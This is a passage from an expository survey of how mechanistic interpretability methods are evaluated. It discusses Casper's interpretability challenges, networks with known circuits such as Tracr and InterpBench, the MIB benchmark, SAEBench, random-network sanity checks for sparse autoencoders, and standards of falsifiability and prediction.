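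$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used the sum on the far right. Their rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures, and causal scrubbing left 93% to 94% of its labels unchanged. Casper confirmed the solution.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. However, he had published the image of the 1 as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule by playing with the network, without looking inside. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. Their account of the network seems right, but nobody measured whether their method was better at finding the rule than trial and error.

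The second network, a one-layer transformer, labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. Casper's program combined several unrelated conditions involving squares, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had mostly memorised the pattern of labels and filled the gaps by interpolation, rather than learning these steps. It computed two quantities from each pair and answered 1 if both passed a threshold. After scrubbing, the network still labelled 94.1% of pairs correctly, down from 98.6%.

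The solvers argued that nobody could read the program from the weights because the weights didn't contain it. They didn't consider this a loss, since knowing the program would not have helped them predict the network. Casper agreed up to a point and declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". But he thought work on convenient examples had encouraged a harmful belief that networks are really running neat programs. If networks mostly interpolate, researchers should expect little from attempts to explain large ones thoroughly, and even a correct explanation may not teach people anything about the subject the network was trained on.

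One network is limited evidence for that conclusion, particularly because Casper deliberately avoided a simple labelling rule. Networks trained on tasks with simpler rules sometimes do contain programs that can be recovered. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes an automatic method that recovered programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks from small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time.

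Another participant later gave a different account of the same transformer. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* lays the pairs out as a grid and argues that the network learns a pattern for each row, such as 0s followed by 1s, and roughly where the pattern changes. The author picked four of the network's 1,024 neurons that together reproduced 98.7% of its answers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's two quantities had reproduced 97.4%. Casper found both projects impressive and noted that their pictures of the same process were fairly different.

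A difference of about one point can't show which of the two accounts is right, especially since the author chose the four neurons deliberately. Their disagreement about the attention heads is easier to test. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought changes in attention were mostly noise, because fixing all eight heads at their average pattern left 92.9% of the answers the same. When the other author fixed only seven heads, the figure was 97.1%, and with six it was 98.9%. Two heads therefore account for most of what attention contributes, which is some evidence that attention does more than add noise.

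### Networks with known circuits

Both accounts of Casper's transformer could be partly wrong, because he knew the program behind the labels but not how the network worked. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the mechanism themselves. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. Its users know what every part of the network does, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds the same mechanism.

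These networks are unusually tidy because no training process has shaped them. A method that depends on each concept having its own place in the activations could do well on them and fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench (2024), a collection of small transformers, is a compromise. The paper trains each network to do a task with a chosen circuit. During training, it swaps activations between inputs and penalises the network if its answer doesn't change as the circuit implies, or if swaps outside the circuit affect the answer. The weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but Furman's doubt about forcing networks to learn a chosen algorithm still applies.

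Known circuits are also useful for checking the tests themselves. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model did well, as they should, but those discovered in trained models were less consistent. For two of the six circuits, removing 20% of their connections hardly affected how well they imitated the model. Explanations based on such circuits might still be mostly right, but they include parts that don't matter much.

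### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. It has separate tracks for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task and for finding where the model represents a particular quantity.

In the circuit track, each method ranks the model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked fraction $k$ and measures how much of the model's performance remains. If $m(k)$ is the performance with that fraction intact, then

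$$f(k) = \frac{m(k) - m(0)}{m(1) - m(0)}, \qquad \text{score} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk.$$

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition using the benchmark, where the score is the area under this curve. A method scores well if small circuits preserve most of the model's performance. The best methods either estimated each component's effect on the answer or learned directly which components to keep. A good score means a method has found parts that matter. It doesn't test explanations of what those parts do, so two people could explain the same circuit differently and get the same score.

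The other track comes closer to testing an explanation. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and researchers believe that some part of its activations records whether to carry a ten. They replace that part with the same part from when the model adds 11 and 22, where there is nothing to carry. If they are right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The benchmark measures how often such replacements change the answer as expected.

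The best method here was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from examples which combination of activations behaves like the chosen quantity. SAE latents did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it is trained on the effect that the benchmark measures. Neurons have no such training, so this can't explain why SAEs did no better than them, and SAEs were developed because neurons are poor units for describing a model. Another SAE might do better, but the result is a more direct failure than losing to a probe because the task tests how the model computes its answer.

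Entrants in the competition improved on the original methods. In one track, combining several circuit-finding methods worked well, and so did ignoring components whose effects were unstable. In the other track, the large gains came from nonlinear methods, some of which used small neural networks to translate between activations and quantities.

These nonlinear methods need an extra check. A flexible enough translator could itself compute whether to carry the ten, then write activations that lead the model to the expected answer. It would score well even if the model had never represented carrying. Researchers could test for this by running the same method on an untrained network, or by using it to look for a quantity that the model does not need for its task. If the method still scores well, its score depends more on the translator than on what the model represents.

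### SAEBench and its eight measures

*SAEBench* was partly a joint effort by people on both sides of the argument about SAEs, since Nanda and Marks helped to design it. It compares more than 200 SAEs of eight designs on eight kinds of measure:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Core measures | How closely the SAE rebuilds the activations, and with how many active latents |
| Automatic interpretability | Whether a language model can label a latent and use the label to predict when it is active |
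| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can detect a concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent fails because a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether researchers can change one fact about something without changing others |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents removes a misleading cue, as in SHIFT |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off latents for one concept leaves other concepts alone |
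| Unlearning | Whether switching off latents removes chosen knowledge from the model |

Absorption is one fault that the core measures don't catch. An SAE may have a latent that seems to respond to words beginning with S but doesn't activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" covers that word. The SAE's training can reward this because it uses one fewer active latent. Someone who trusted the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't recognised that "short" begins with S.

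Better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably improve results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small set of general latents inside larger, more detailed sets, did slightly worse than other designs on these core measures. But they were considerably better at keeping concepts separate, and their lead grew as the SAEs got larger. Researchers choosing an SAE by its reconstruction score would have rejected the better design for separating concepts. This is consistent with the probing study's comparison of older and newer designs.

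None of the eight measures compares an SAE's latents with a known list of the model's concepts, because no such list exists. Unlearning and probing mainly test usefulness. Absorption and RAVEL are better tests of whether a latent stands for the concept in its label, but they cover only the concepts that somebody thought to include.

### Testing SAEs against randomness

A score is not much evidence for an explanation of a trained network if the same method scores as well on a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to criticize saliency maps, and Marks and others had tried it informally on SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies it to Pythia language models of many sizes. In many settings, SAEs trained on random networks got reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores similar to those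 of SAEs trained on the trained models.

The likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which words it received, and latents for single words are easy to label. Such a label may be true, but it describes the text rather than what the network has learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead fixed parts of the SAE at random values. The resulting SAE did nearly as well as a fully trained one at producing interpretable latents, detecting concepts and editing the model. In a separate test on artificial data, SAEs reproduced about 70% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features built into the data. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well and still get most of their underlying features wrong.

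SAE researchers can fairly reply that average scores miss differences that people can see, as in Marks's informal test. A latent that responds to the same idea in several languages would be harder to get from a random network, which has not learned that the words are related. Measuring how abstract latents are might therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones better than asking whether someone can label the latents.

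The comparison with the dead salmon in the brain scanner is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on high scores alone to claim that a model has learned certain concepts. It doesn't apply to claims that rest on other evidence, such as the effect of Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent on Claude's conversations, since a random network doesn't produce coherent conversation to steer. It also doesn't apply to the flaws researchers found in datasets, because anyone can confirm them by reading the texts, even if the latents had come from an untrained network.

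The random SAEs cast doubt on a wider range of claims, including some about editing. If an SAE with random parts can edit a model about as well as a trained one, a successful edit is poor evidence that training found the model's own concepts. The edit still works, which may be enough for someone who only wants to change the model.

### Falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets out standards for deciding when an explanation is good enough to use in judging a model. An explanation is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on different kinds of input. It is predictive if people can use it to predict what the model will do in conditions they haven't tried.

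The paper's main example is a model that translates from English to Spanish, where the word for "doctor" depends on the doctor's sex. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model use the masculine form. They might conclude that the neuron detects doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or that it detects men, which would mean the model is just following Spanish grammar. Both explanations fit every example in the data, and causal scrubbing can't distinguish them because it only uses inputs from that data. But they predict different translations of a sentence that says the doctor is a woman, so testing one such sentence could show which explanation is wrong.

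These are the paper's grades for the four families of methods:

| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

SAEs get a "No" because their latents depend on the data and can differ between training runs. In one study, a latent for refusing requests, found with chat data, did not carry over to web text. The authors assigned the grades by judgement rather than by a scoring procedure, so another group might grade the same methods differently.

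Still, the standards help show what benchmark scores leave out. Most scores come from new examples of a familiar kind, where a wrong explanation can score as well as the right one. In a stronger test, researchers would write down in advance what their explanation predicts for unfamiliar inputs on which a rival explanation predicts something else.

### Comparing results from different papers

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) complains that most interpretability studies use their own improvised evaluations, which makes it difficult to compare methods or measure progress. The results of causal scrubbing show how easily similar numbers can mislead. Redwood's 88% for the bracket network refers to loss, with shuffled labels as zero. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's 94% for the digit network is the share of labels that stayed the same. Since that network puts about half of the pictures in each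 class, random guessing would preserve about 50%. On a scale where guessing scores zero, their result becomes

$$\frac{94 - 50}{100 - 50} = 88\%.$$

The two figures now match, but they still measure different things, because loss also depends on how confident the network is. A few confident mistakes can raise the loss a lot while hardly changing the share of correct labels.

Methods also differ in the resources they require. DAS requires labeled examples of the quantity being sought, while an SAE requires no labels but a lot of computing power at the start. The computation required for causal scrubbing can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, so researchers have a reason to test simpler explanations, which also tend to score higher. If a table of scores doesn't report labels, access and computing time, a method can therefore look better just because it used more of them.

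Shared benchmarks reveal some of these differences, but researchers can then tune their methods to the benchmark, which is Goodhart's law again. Casper also warned against this, although he thought benchmarks had driven engineering progress in computer vision and language more than anything else had. His own challenge was hard to tune for because nobody knew the programs in advance, but he couldn't reuse them once he had published them. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* avoids this problem by releasing a new puzzle each month except during the summer break, such as a small network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence. Doing the same with large language models would be much harder, because someone would have to train each new model to use a known mechanism and then check that it did.
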